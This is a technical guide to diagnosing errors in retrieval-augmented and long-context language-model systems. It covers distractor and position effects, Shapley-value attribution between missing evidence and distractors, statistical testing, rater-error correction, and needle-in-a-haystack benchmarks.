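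In newer tests too, similar text lowers scores more than plain searching does. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs*, hid labelled questions in unrelated documents of up to 128,000 tokens and asked models to find and answer particular ones. Qwen3-30B-A3B-thinking, a reasoning model, scored 74% when the labels were distinct and 42% when some labels were nearly alike or the text contained conflicting entries. Almost every model tested lost a third or more of its score. The two tests differ in more than their distractors, so the gap is only a rough measure of the effect of similar text.

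### Why a few rivals outweigh thousands of neutral tokens

A language model takes in text through attention, which gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. If the evidence has score s and each other token j has score sⱼ, the weight on the evidence is

a = eˢ / (eˢ + Σ eˢʲ)

In an invented example, the evidence scores 10 and each of 1,000 neutral tokens scores 0, so the evidence gets 96% of the attention weight. Adding one rival that also scores 10 cuts the evidence's share to 49%. Real models combine many such calculations, but the example shows why a near-copy of the evidence can do more damage than pages of unrelated text.

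Liu directly measured the share of attention that the evidence kept in five small models over about 126,000 trials. This share explained 35–58% of the variation in the models' losses, while input length explained 2–8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the share fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. Liu observed the attention without changing it, so the share is a good predictor of the loss but not yet a proven cause.

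In Liu's test, filler sentences did the most harm when they gave the same river a different code. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, models answered 97–100% of questions correctly when there was no such sentence and 25–52% when there was at least one. Sentences in the same format about other things, such as the code of a mountain, had little effect.

This may not be a long-context error. If a text gives the river two codes and nothing indicates which is right, the question has no definite answer and the text is not sufficient context. A reader that picks the wrong code has guessed, and it would have to guess with a short input too. Real collections often contain conflicting documents, such as last year's and this year's versions of a price list. Evaluators should check whether the input contradicts itself before attributing the error to the reader.

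### Many short documents or a few long ones

In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of documents matters when the number of tokens is fixed. They used questions from MuSiQue, which has 20 paragraphs per question, and 2WikiMultiHopQA, which has 10. They removed distractors step by step until only the two to four gold paragraphs were left. At each step, they lengthened the remaining paragraphs with neighbouring text from the same Wikipedia pages, so the total length and the position of the evidence stayed about the same.

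Most models did better with fewer documents, by 5–10% on MuSiQue and 10–20% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. For example, on MuSiQue inputs of 2,500 to 3,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-70B had an F1 score of 0.37 when the input contained only the lengthened gold paragraphs and 0.28 when it contained all 20 paragraphs. Qwen2.5 did about equally well regardless of the number of documents. Memorized answers cannot explain these results, because no model scored above 0.08 without documents.

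The inputs were only about 2,000 tokens long, so an evaluator should not expect the same figures at 50,000. Changing the document count also changed the kind of text in the input. The distractor paragraphs came from pages chosen to resemble the question, while the text that replaced them came partly from the gold pages, so it may be less confusing and may repeat a needed fact.

Levy and colleagues partly tested this by using random Wikipedia paragraphs as distractors. The large models then did better on MuSiQue as the number of documents grew, which suggests that similarity had caused the earlier harm, but they did much worse on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The number of documents may matter by itself in some settings, but the evidence is mixed. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) found a clearer effect in a different task, where a model handles many separate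 items in one input. Performance fell slightly at 20 to 100 items and collapsed at larger numbers, and the number of items had a stronger effect than the length of the input.

### Position and order

The best-known experiment on position is in *Lost in the Middle*, by Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023). They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and, for each one, built inputs of 10, 20 or 30 short passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. A retriever chose the other passages, so the distractors were on topic. They then varied the position of the answer passage in the list.

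Most models did best when the answer passage came first or last and worst when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy varied by more than 20 points depending on the passage's position. It scored 88.3% with only the answer passage and 56.1% with no documents. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the middle, it did worse than with no documents.

A badly placed answer can therefore make a perfect search look useless, and make retrieving more passages look pointless. When Liu and colleagues used a retriever to supply the passages, giving the model 50 instead of 20 raised accuracy by only about 1.5 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1 point for Claude-1.3, even though the larger sets contained the answer more often.

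They also tested whether the curve came from a learned habit of trusting the top results, since search results usually come ranked. They shuffled the distractors and told the model that the order was random. The curve kept its shape, so this habit does not seem to explain it.

In a simpler test, the model had to return the value stored under a random key in a long list. The long-input version of GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 45.6% when the key was in the worst position of a 300-item list, but 100% when the question appeared both before and after the list. Repeating the question helped little when the model had to answer from passages. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect on the list wherever the key was, but did not do nearly as well with passages. A model's ability to find an exact string therefore does not reliably predict how well it uses retrieved text.

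All these models date from 2023, and the effect has weakened since. Chroma tested 18 newer models with one planted sentence and found no notable difference between eleven positions. But a planted sentence is easier to find than a passage among similar ones, so position is still worth checking.

### What has shrunk in newer models

Irrelevant text now lowers the strongest models' accuracy very little on average. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on each benchmark, and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1. Llama-3.1-8B had lost 12 points on MMLU with 7,500 blank tokens before the questions, but that test used different questions and filler. Some newer models are less steady. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on a set of factual questions, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite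 gained 8.5 on a set of hard science questions.

These questions came directly after the filler, with no documents to search. Models also lose accuracy when they have to find evidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six leading laboratories on the relevant material alone and on the same material buried in noise. All six lost accuracy when the evidence was buried. Their scores were within 6.5 points of each other on clean inputs, but 13.9 points apart on questions with buried evidence that needed four or five steps. The ranking also changed, so a team that picks a reader by its evidence-only score could easily pick the wrong one.

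Input length affects reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, in a less visible way. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) gave maths problems to Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B with and without long irrelevant text, and found that the extra text shortened their reasoning. Qwen3-32B's written reasoning showed no confusion. It identified the text as irrelevant and continued with the problem. Reading the reasoning will therefore not always reveal that input length changed the outcome, so evaluators should also log the length of the reasoning.

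Stable averages also hide changes on individual questions. Zhang and colleagues asked each question 20 times with the made-up words and 20 times without, and corrected for the differences expected from repeated sampling alone. On the science questions, GPT-5.5's average rose by only 0.6 points because gains of roughly 2.8 points and losses of 2.2 nearly cancelled out. The mean absolute change per question was 4.9 points. On a harder version of MMLU, the tenth of questions that improved most and the tenth that declined most accounted for 88% of the total change, and GPT-5.4 lost an average of 26 points on the tenth it handled worst with the added text. Different models did worse on different questions, and more reasoning only partly reduced the problem.

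This complicates the trimmed-input test, because adding other irrelevant text might have corrected the answer too. As with repaired inputs, the evaluator should run each version several times. If the reader gets the original input right in 1 run of 10 and the trimmed input right in 9, the removed text almost certainly mattered. If the counts are 4 and 6, chance could easily explain the difference, and the evaluator should record the error as undetermined.

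## Calculate how much each cause contributes

By asking the same questions with different inputs, an evaluator can also estimate how many points of accuracy each cause costs. In an invented example, a system answers 100 of 200 questions correctly. The evaluator then asks all 200 again with the trimmed, repaired and evidence-only inputs, which remove the distractors, add the missing evidence, or do both:

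| | Distractors kept | Distractors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence as retrieved | Retrieved input: 100 correct (50%) | Trimmed input: 120 correct (60%) |
| Evidence complete | Repaired input: 140 correct (70%) | Evidence-only input: 170 correct (85%) |

The reader scores 35 points higher on the evidence-only input than on the retrieved input, and the evaluator wants to divide those points between missing evidence and distractors. Here "distractors" covers everything that trimming changes, including input length. Further tests can separate these effects. The reader still gets 30 questions (15 points) wrong with the evidence alone. Neither cause explains these errors, which suggest a problem with reasoning, memory, labels or grading.

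### The order of the changes matters

If the evaluator adds the missing evidence first, accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, so missing evidence seems to account for 20 points of lost accuracy. Removing the distractors then raises accuracy to 85%, so they seem to account for 15. If the evaluator removes the distractors first, accuracy rises to 60%, and adding the evidence then raises it to 85%, so distractors seem to account for 10 points and missing evidence for 25. The total is 35 points in either order, but the split between the two causes depends on which one the evaluator fixes first.

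The two changes gain 20 and 10 points alone, or 30 in total, but 35 together. The extra 5 points count toward whichever change is made second, so each change's measured contribution depends on the order.

Changes can also overlap. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) tested 17 combinations of improvements to RAG systems, and each gained less than the sum of its parts, with a median shortfall of 41%. One combination of three changes should have raised a measure of search quality by 46.6% but raised it by 17.2%, probably because two of the changes partly duplicated each other. Gains in faithfulness came much closer to adding up, so the size of the overlap depends on what the evaluator measures.

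Some published analyses try only one order. *LUCID* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5-mini judged steps of reasoning. The model's accuracy fell from 76.6% to 55.0% when the prompt contained retrieved examples instead of the earlier steps. Restoring the earlier steps and keeping the examples raised accuracy to 69.9%, so *LUCID* attributes 14.9 of the lost points to the missing steps and 6.7 to irrelevant examples. Trying the other order would require a prompt with neither the steps nor the examples. If accuracy with that prompt were 65%, for example, 11.6 points would be attributed to the missing steps and 10 to the examples.

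### Average the two orders

The usual remedy is to calculate the split for every order and take the average. This average is called the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a game. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) recommends the same method to banks for tracing an error in predicted loan losses to separate models of early repayment, default and the loss after a default.

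With A for accuracy, the two shares are:

- Missing evidence = ½ [(A(repaired) − A(retrieved)) + (A(evidence-only) − A(trimmed))] = ½ (20 + 25) = 22.5 points
- Distractors = ½ [(A(trimmed) − A(retrieved)) + (A(evidence-only) − A(repaired))] = ½ (10 + 15) = 12.5 points

These add up to 35. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) notes that every order splits the whole gap exactly, so the average does too. *Compositional RL* (2026), which uses the Shapley value to credit the members of a team of language models, lists four properties that only the Shapley value combines. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable contributors get equal shares, and a contributor that never changes the result gets nothing. The shares for several problems combined also equal the sum of the shares for each problem, so an evaluator can calculate shares for each question and then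 add them.

Splitting the extra 5 points evenly is a convention that no experiment could confirm. For a practical decision, one of the original figures is often more useful. A team that improves only its search can gain at most 20 points, or up to 25 if it has already removed the distractors.

The method also works for more than two changes, but each added change doubles the number of inputs. Three changes need eight inputs and have six possible orders. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) reports HotpotQA results for all 32 combinations of five AI agent components. Access to tools raised the score by 0.177 on average. Planning lowered it by 0.029 (95% interval 0.003 to 0.055), so a Shapley share can be negative.

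### Go question by question

Overall scores do not show which questions each change fixed. Assume for now that neither change ever turns a right answer wrong. The 100 wrong answers in the example then fall into five groups, and the last two columns give each cause's Shapley share of the fixed errors:

| Errors | Repaired input | Trimmed input | Evidence-only input | What fixes them | Missing evidence | Distractors |
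|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | right | wrong | right | Only adding evidence | 35 | 0 |
| 15 | wrong | right | right | Only trimming | 0 | 15 |
| 5 | right | right | right | Either change | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 15 | wrong | wrong | right | Both changes together | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 30 | wrong | wrong | wrong | Neither | 0 | 0 |

The shares come to 45 and 25 questions, the same 22.5 and 12.5 points as before. The table also shows where the extra 5 points come from. Fifteen errors need both changes, and either change alone fixes another 5. The difference of 10 questions is 5% of 200.

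*FARSIQA* (2025), which describes a system for answering questions about Islam, gives each error a single label, as *RAGExplorer* does. It prompts a language model to find the "single, primary point of failure" and to choose the earliest one. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) reports that retrieval failures made up 32.5% of its system's errors overall and 47% on TriviaQA. The shares of its error categories add up to 100%.

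In the example, blaming the earliest fault for every error would label 55 of the 70 fixable errors as retrieval errors. Blaming the distractors whenever trimming plays a part would label only 35 as retrieval errors. Neither count is a good guide to how many errors a repair would fix. A team using the first count would expect perfect search to fix 55 errors, but it would fix only 40 because the other 15 also need trimming. The team also would not learn that trimming alone, which may be much cheaper than a new retriever, would fix 5 of the 55.

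*Doctor-RAG* (2026) describes a tool that diagnoses a failure and then repairs the step it identifies as the cause. Repairs succeeded more often when the diagnosis was correct, but the tool also fixed some failures it had misdiagnosed, possibly because more than one repair would have worked for them.

Real data will also violate the assumption that no change turns a right answer wrong. Four right-or-wrong results allow 16 patterns per question, and the assumption rules out ten of them. For example, a reader may answer correctly from the retrieved input and wrongly from the trimmed one, either because trimming removed a useful passage that had no gold label or because the reader's answers vary between runs. Evaluators should count these cases. A repair that fixes 46 answers and breaks 6 has the same net gain as one that fixes 40 and breaks none, but its inserted passages may have displaced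 useful ones.

### Published splits

Most published splits sort the questions by whether the search found all the evidence and compare the two groups, without repairing the input. Sourati and colleagues did this for questions about PDF files. GPT-5.4 scored 8.0 points lower with the top three retrieved pages than with the gold pages (95% interval 5.7 to 10.3). Questions for which the search had missed a gold page accounted for 5.1 of those points, or 63%.

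The Gemini models often misread the right page. Even with every gold page in the input, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9, or 83–88% of their overall gaps. The Claude models and GPT-6 Astra lost only 1.9 to 4.2 points when they had every gold page, and 35 to 39 when a page was missing.

In the invented example, missing evidence accounts for 22.5 of the 35 points, or 64%. That is almost the same as the GPT-5.4 result, but the GPT-5.4 result comes from sorting errors by coverage. That method attributes every point lost on an incomplete input to retrieval, even if recovering the point also requires trimming the input. In the example, it would attribute at least 55 of the 70 fixable errors, or 27.5 points, to retrieval.

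A benchmark of 436 questions on combustion science has enough published detail to show the arithmetic. *A unified foundational framework for knowledge injection and evaluation* (2026) reports 87.3% accuracy with the source passage alone and 58.2% with the top five search results. The search found the source passage for 43.7% of questions. Accuracy was about 70% on those and 50% on the rest, so the gap is roughly

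0.437 × (87.3 − 70) + 0.563 × (87.3 − 50) = 7.6 + 21.0 = 28.6 points

Apart from rounding, this matches the measured gap of 29 points, and about three-quarters of the gap comes from questions whose source passage was missing. The calculation assumes that the reader would score 87.3% on both groups with the source passage alone, but questions whose source passage the search missed may also be harder to answer. The reader scored 50% without the source passage and 23% with no documents, so other passages probably contained many of the answers. The benchmark includes only questions that GPT-5 could answer from the cited sentences, which raises the evidence-only score and probably widens the gap.

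### Allow for noise

On a 50-question test, each answer changes the score by 2 points. If the true accuracy is 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 14 points either way with 50 questions and about 7 with 200. In their 50-question pilot, Banerjee and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better with the top 200 passages than with all the gold articles. With 200 questions and the citation prompt, it did better with the gold articles, 54% to 52%. That difference is also well within the margin of error, so it is weak evidence about which input works better.

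Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of noise. One is the choice of questions, since another 200 might be easier or harder. The other is that a model may answer the same question differently each time. If the evaluator runs each question K times and averages the results, the variance of the score is

(variance between questions + variance between runs / K) / number of questions

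Repeated runs therefore reduce only the second kind of noise, but Wang found that this kind is usually the larger one in comparisons of two models on the same questions.

With repeated runs, the evaluator can also calculate the shares from success rates, so that a lucky answer does not count as a repair. Suppose the reader is right in 2 of 10 runs on the retrieved input, 3 on the trimmed input, 7 on the repaired input and 9 on the evidence-only input. Missing evidence then accounts for ½ [(7 − 2) + (9 − 3)] = 5.5 of the 7 additional correct answers, and distractors account for ½ [(3 − 2) + (9 − 7)] = 1.5.

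**Paired tests.** *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the difference on each question instead of comparing two overall scores, because some questions are hard under any condition. In Wang's example, a programming test of 164 questions, the smallest significant difference is about 11 points when comparing overall scores, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and repeated runs.

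For right-or-wrong answers, the standard paired test is McNemar's. It uses only the questions whose result differs between the two inputs, and checks whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other by more than chance would explain. *evalci*, a software library for such tests (Chandrahas, 2026), calculates the probability exactly when fewer than 25 questions changed and approximates it otherwise.

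Trimming gained 20 questions in the example. If it fixed 20 answers and broke none, the probability of a split at least this uneven by chance is about 0.000002. If it fixed 60 and broke 40, the net gain is the same, but the probability is 0.06, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Pothuru and colleagues got an even less certain result when they compared two ways of finding the faulty step in 51 failed runs. Only the first method was right in 11 runs and only the second in 6, so the first led by about 10 points, but the probability is 0.33.

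**Bootstrap intervals.** A bootstrap gives a margin of error for each Shapley share, which McNemar's test does not. The evaluator draws 200 questions at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, keeps each question's four results together, and recalculates the shares. The evaluator does this perhaps 10,000 times and, for each share, takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the recalculated values.

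For the invented example, this gives roughly 17 to 28 points for missing evidence and 8 to 17 for distractors. Missing evidence contributes 10 points more than distractors, with an interval of about 3 to 17, so it is probably the bigger cause. With 50 questions in the same proportions, that interval would be about −4 to 24, and the evaluator could not tell which cause was bigger.

All runs of a question must stay together in each draw, because treating five runs of 200 questions as 1,000 separate answers makes the interval too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. Questions about the same document are not independent either, so Sourati and colleagues resampled whole documents.

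An evaluator who tests many readers and retrievers will also find some differences by chance, and should use a stricter significance threshold. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) is a good example. It compares commercial RAG systems on 1,000 questions with three runs each, using a bootstrap over questions and a correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI's system scored highest, but its lead over Gemini narrowly missed the corrected threshold.

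### Correct for the rater's mistakes

An evaluator may use an automatic rater to estimate how often the search returned insufficient context. The rater's sensitivity is the share of insufficient inputs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sufficient inputs that it does not flag. The best rater that Joren and colleagues tested scored about 93% on both.

Suppose it checks 1,000 inputs, of which 100 are insufficient. It flags 93 of those and also 7% of the other 900, which is 63. The total is 156, so a true share of 10% reads as 15.6%, and 40% of the flagged inputs are false alarms. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general relationship:

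observed share = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true share + (1 − specificity)

Rearranging it gives a correction that dates from 1978:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.156 + 0.93 − 1) / (0.93 + 0.93 − 1) = 0.086 / 0.86 = 0.10, which is the true share.

This rater distorts small shares the most in relative terms. It reports a true share of 2% as 8.7%, more than four times too high. At a true share of 50%, its two kinds of mistake cancel out and it reports 50%. If the observed share is below the false-alarm rate of 7%, the formula gives a negative number, and the evaluator can only conclude that the true share is small.

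The corrected figure is also uncertain because the sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the margin of error that accounts for this. With the 115 labelled cases of Joren and colleagues and 200 rated inputs, the corrected estimate is 10%, but the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%. Even with an unlimited number of rated inputs, the margin would be nearly 7 points either way. When the share is small, almost all of that remaining margin comes from uncertainty about the false alarm rate, so people should mostly label sufficient inputs. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten sufficient and ten insufficient inputs, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

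The correction also works only if the rater's accuracy rates hold for the questions being rated. The rater makes far more mistakes on MuSiQue than on its test cases, so using 93% for both rates there changes the share of rejected contexts only from 55.4% to 56.3%, still far above the likely true share of 22%. Even a good correction fixes only the overall share and doesn't identify which of the 156 flagged inputs are the 63 false alarms.

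### What to report

The most useful numbers to publish are the four raw scores, since anyone can recalculate either order from them, together with the number of questions and runs. The results for the invented example fit in a few lines:

- Missing evidence costs 20 to 25 points, depending on the order (average 22.5, 95% interval 17 to 28).
- Distractors cost 10 to 15 points (average 12.5, interval 8 to 17).
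- Of the 100 errors, adding evidence alone fixes 35, trimming alone fixes 15, either fixes 5, and 15 need both. The other 30 remain.
- Neither change broke a correct answer.

When shares depend on an automatic rater, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends stating whether they are raw or corrected, how many labelled cases the correction used, and which sources of randomness the interval covers. It also advises against using the same rater error rates for several systems without a good reason. This matters when a team compares two retrievers, because the better one may return more passages that nearly answer the question, and the rater may misjudge those more often.

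## Use needle-in-a-haystack tests

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, an evaluator inserts a known fact (the needle) into a long text (the haystack) and asks the reader model about it. The reader receives the whole text, so retrieval cannot have missed the evidence. The evaluator can therefore test the reader before connecting it to a retriever.

### The original test

Gregory Kamradt published the original test in 2023. The haystack was a collection of Paul Graham's essays, and the needle was a sentence saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. The model had to name the best thing to do in San Francisco. Kamradt repeated the question with texts of many lengths and, at each length, moved the needle from the start of the text to the end. The results form a grid of text length against needle depth. GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, began to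 miss the needle in texts of more than about 73,000 tokens, mostly when it lay between 7% and 50% of the way in.

The short texts in the grid serve as a control. If a reader answers correctly at 2,000 tokens but incorrectly at 100,000, the failure fits the definition of a long-context error. If it also fails at 2,000 tokens, the cause is probably the question, the prompt or the grader.

A correct answer shows that the reader can find a fact of that kind at that context length and depth. The reader might still miss a fact worded differently from the question, confuse it with a similar one, or fail to combine it with another. The test also doesn't measure how well the system's search works.

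A wrong answer on a needle test can't be a retrieval error, but it may have a cause other than the model overlooking the needle. The text may have been longer than the model's context window, so the software cut the needle off. The prompt may have made the model too ready to decline to answer, or the needle may have contradicted something the model learned in training. Once an evaluator has excluded these causes, the model most likely failed to find the needle, because a model that finds it only has to repeat it.

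### Harder needles

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Reward Engineering* that the original test is largely saturated on recent models, meaning that most now score too close to 100% for the test to tell them apart. One reason is that Kamradt's question repeats words from the needle, so a model can find the sentence by matching them. Three later benchmarks made the task harder in different ways.

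RULER, which Hsieh and colleagues released in 2024, has thirteen tasks. Eight are variants of needle retrieval, including some with several needles. In the others, the model tracks the values of variables, picks out the most common words, or answers multi-hop questions. Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models that accepted inputs of at least 32,000 tokens, and only about half still performed satisfactorily at that length.

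In BABILong, also from 2024, the needles are short facts scattered through the text of books, and the model has to reason over them. It might read that Mary picked up an apple and, many pages later, that she went to the kitchen, and then have to say where the apple is. Other questions involve counting or negation. Kuratov and colleagues, who built BABILong, found that popular models of the time effectively used only 10–20% of the text.

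NoLiMa (Modarressi and colleagues, 2025), the source of the brandade question, removes the words shared by the question and the needle. At 32,000 tokens, 10 of the 12 models tested scored less than half what they had scored in short texts. GPT-4o did better than most but still fell from about 99% to 70%.

RULER and BABILong are still hard at greater lengths. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) gave whole texts to GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model that accepts about a million tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol found 65.5% of the required answers on RULER at 256,000 and 500,000 tokens, and correctly answered 70.7% of BABILong questions on texts of 64,000 to 1 million tokens.

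It also scored only 80% on Kamradt's test, which is hard to reconcile with saturation. The grid had 125 cases, with texts from 16,000 to about 500,000 tokens, so the model failed exactly 25, while Claude Opus 4.5 failed exactly 50. Such round numbers would make sense if whole blocks of the grid failed together, most likely those with the longest texts. This is easy to explain for Opus 4.5, whose window holds only 200,000 tokens, so it cannot have read the longest texts in full. The original test may therefore be saturated at ordinary lengths but not at the longest ones.

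### Two facts in up to a million characters

In October 2026, Banerjee and colleagues published several new needle tests with texts from 10,000 to 1 million characters, or very roughly 2,000 to 200,000 tokens. The simplest haystack is a shuffled list of one-sentence facts drawn from a pool of 66,834, with two related facts inserted at random positions. For example, the two facts might be that Himalaya Inc. launched a smart wearable called FitBand and that Himalaya Inc. is based in Mumbai. The question is then which smart wearable was launched by a company based in Mumbai.

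They wrote ten such pairs and ran 100 trials at each length, using a new list for each trial. At 10,000 characters, the leading models answered correctly and cited both lines in at least 98% of trials, so the questions themselves were not too hard.

Length made little difference, probably because the filler looks so different from the planted facts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at 98% or above at every length, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 93% and 100% up to 700,000 characters.

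The example also lets a reader name FitBand without knowing where the company is based if FitBand is the only smart wearable in the text. That is likely, because the filler was chosen not to resemble the needles. Planting a second wearable from a company in another city would force the reader to use both facts.

Their adaptation of NoLiMa still separated the models. The haystack was text from books, and there were three versions of the needle:

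- With a single needle, the text says only that Stuart is vegan, and the reader must know from training that brandade contains fish.
- With two needles, the text also says that brandade is a fish-based dish, so it contains every fact the answer needs.
- With contradictory needles, the added fact is false. For example, the text says that falafel contains minced lamb or that people brew black coffee in steamed whole milk. A reader that follows the text should conclude that the vegan cannot eat falafel.

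In the two-needle version, Gemini 3 Flash cited each line more than 99% of the time and GPT-5 more than 95%. GPT-4o cited the line about the person 71% of the time and the line about the food 21%. o3-mini cited the person line 55% of the time and the food line 88%, and Nemotron-3.5-Lightning cited them 12% and 7% of the time, respectively.

Contradictory needles reduced most models' scores further. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash still answered most questions correctly but cited their evidence less reliably. Scores for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the Claude Sonnet models fell more sharply. Nemotron's accuracy fell from 12% to 5%.

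Comparing the last two versions helps to separate the effect of memory from the effect of length. The texts are equally long and the needles are in the same places, so the extra errors in the contradictory version probably come from the conflict with what the model already knows. GLM-5.2 got 21% of the answers wrong when the text agreed with common knowledge and another 7 points wrong when the text contradicted it, so memory explains only a small part of its failures.

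The samples were small, with four needle sentences at four depths for each length. On texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models scored 9 to 19 points higher when Banerjee and colleagues asked them to cite lines as well as answer. The models could therefore have found the needle in at least some of the cases they failed when asked only for an answer.

You can also use these haystacks to test a search. Banerjee and colleagues ranked the lines by their similarity to the question and counted how many lines a system would have to retrieve to be sure of including the needed evidence. For two-hop questions, it had to retrieve about a fifth of the text, which was 1,900 characters of a 10,000-character text and more than 202,000 characters of a million-character text. The brandade question is hard for both a retriever and a reader because the line about being vegan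 looks nothing like the question.

### Scattered facts and cautious prompts

In practice, evidence is often spread through a long document, and prompts often tell the model not to invent answers. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) tested four models under both conditions in *Not All Needles Are Found*. Their haystack was Balzac's *La Comédie Humaine*, a cycle of novels about 2 million tokens long, summarised to the lengths they needed. They planted invented facts about its characters so that the models could not answer from memory.

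Each quiz had 30 questions. Some asked for stated facts, some required an inference, and some had no answer in the text. In the main experiment, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili put the facts together in one paragraph and moved it through ten depths at each of ten context lengths. They ran every quiz with a standard prompt and again with a stricter one, which told the model to answer "Not mentioned" if the information was absent and ended with "Don't make it up."

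Another experiment used ten facts scattered through a maximum-length text in nine patterns. The table gives accuracy on stated facts at each model's maximum length. The last column is the average over the nine patterns.

| Model | Maximum length (tokens) | Facts together, standard prompt | Facts together, strict prompt | Facts scattered, standard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 99% | 97% | 81% |
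| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 128,000 | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 272,000 | 89% | 72% | 72% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 175,000 | 68% | 67% | 34% |

The strict prompt barely affected three of the models, but ChatGPT-5-mini lost 17 points on stated facts and 20 on inferences. Its accuracy on questions with no answer rose from 73% to 90%. Its average loss on stated facts across all ten lengths was only 6 points, so the loss was concentrated in the longer texts. An evaluator who ran only the strict prompt would see accuracy fall sharply as the text grew and would probably blame length alone. Running both prompts shows how much of the loss comes from excess caution.

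Scattering the facts seems to have hurt every model except DeepSeek-V3.2. The effect was largest for Claude 4.5 Haiku, whose accuracy on inferences also fell, from 48% to 18%. The nine patterns include only 90 answers per model, and their depths differ from those in the main experiment, so these effect sizes are rough estimates.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili attribute the effect, which they call "distributional collapse", to the scattering of facts, but their most dramatic result does not support that explanation well. With the standard prompt, ChatGPT-5-mini found all ten stated facts when they were evenly spread through the text, and none when they were bunched tightly around the middle. If scattering were the problem, the evenly spread facts should have been harder to find.

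The model also found all ten facts when most of them lay near the start or end of the text. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili report a probability of about 0.00001 that the difference between this result and the one for bunched facts arose by chance. That calculation treats the ten answers in a quiz as independent, but the model wrote them all in a single response. When the facts were bunched, the model also got every inference question wrong and every unanswerable question right, as it would have if it had answered "not mentioned" to all thirty questions. The comparison may therefore be between one good response and one blanket refusal. Repeating each pattern with different facts would show whether the refusal was a fluke.

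### A haystack made of search results

In most of these tests the filler has little to do with the question, whereas a retriever returns the passages most like it. HaystackCraft, the benchmark that Li and colleagues built, uses such passages as filler. It has 500 questions, 80% of them multi-hop, and a copy of English Wikipedia from April 2025 with almost 7 million articles. Li and colleagues built each input as follows:

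1. They put all the gold articles for the question into the input, whether or not the retriever would have found them.
2. They ranked the rest of Wikipedia for the question with a retriever.
3. They added the highest-ranked articles that were not gold until the input reached a budget of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, cutting the last article to fit.
4. They put all the articles in the retriever's order, or shuffled them.

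The first step keeps retrieval errors out of the test, and the third supplies the distractors that a real system would return. When the articles are in ranked order, a weak retriever can still affect the results by ranking the gold article low and so placing it deep in the input, which the shuffled version checks for.

The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for the twelve models, with distractors from a dense retriever. All columns use ranked order except the last, which is the average of three shuffles.

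| Model | Gold only | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 128K, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 76 | 75 | 73 | 74 | 70 | 67 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 72 | 71 | 71 | 70 | 65 | 63 | 63 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71 | 69 | 69 | 69 | 64 | 62 | 57 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72 | 69 | 69 | 66 | 65 | 61 | 57 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70 | 68 | 66 | 63 | 61 | 60 | 57 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 70 | 68 | 65 | 62 | 59 | 49 |
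| Gemma-3-27B | 68 | 64 | 61 | 56 | 53 | 49 | 35 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 67 | 61 | 57 | 52 | 48 | 42 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | 62 | 56 | 52 | 50 | 46 | 42 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 56 | 53 | 47 | 43 | 39 | 36 | 30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 | 57 | 53 | 45 | 40 | 32 | 33 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 68 | 64 | 62 | 54 | 46 | 26 | 26 |

The gap between the gold-only column and the others shows the combined effect of length and distractors. For o4-mini, that gap is 9 points at 128,000 tokens, but the model falls 24 points short of a perfect score even with the gold articles alone. Most of its shortfall therefore has another cause, such as reasoning mistakes or the strict scoring. For Llama-3.1-70B, the added articles lower the score by 42 points, more than all the other causes combined.

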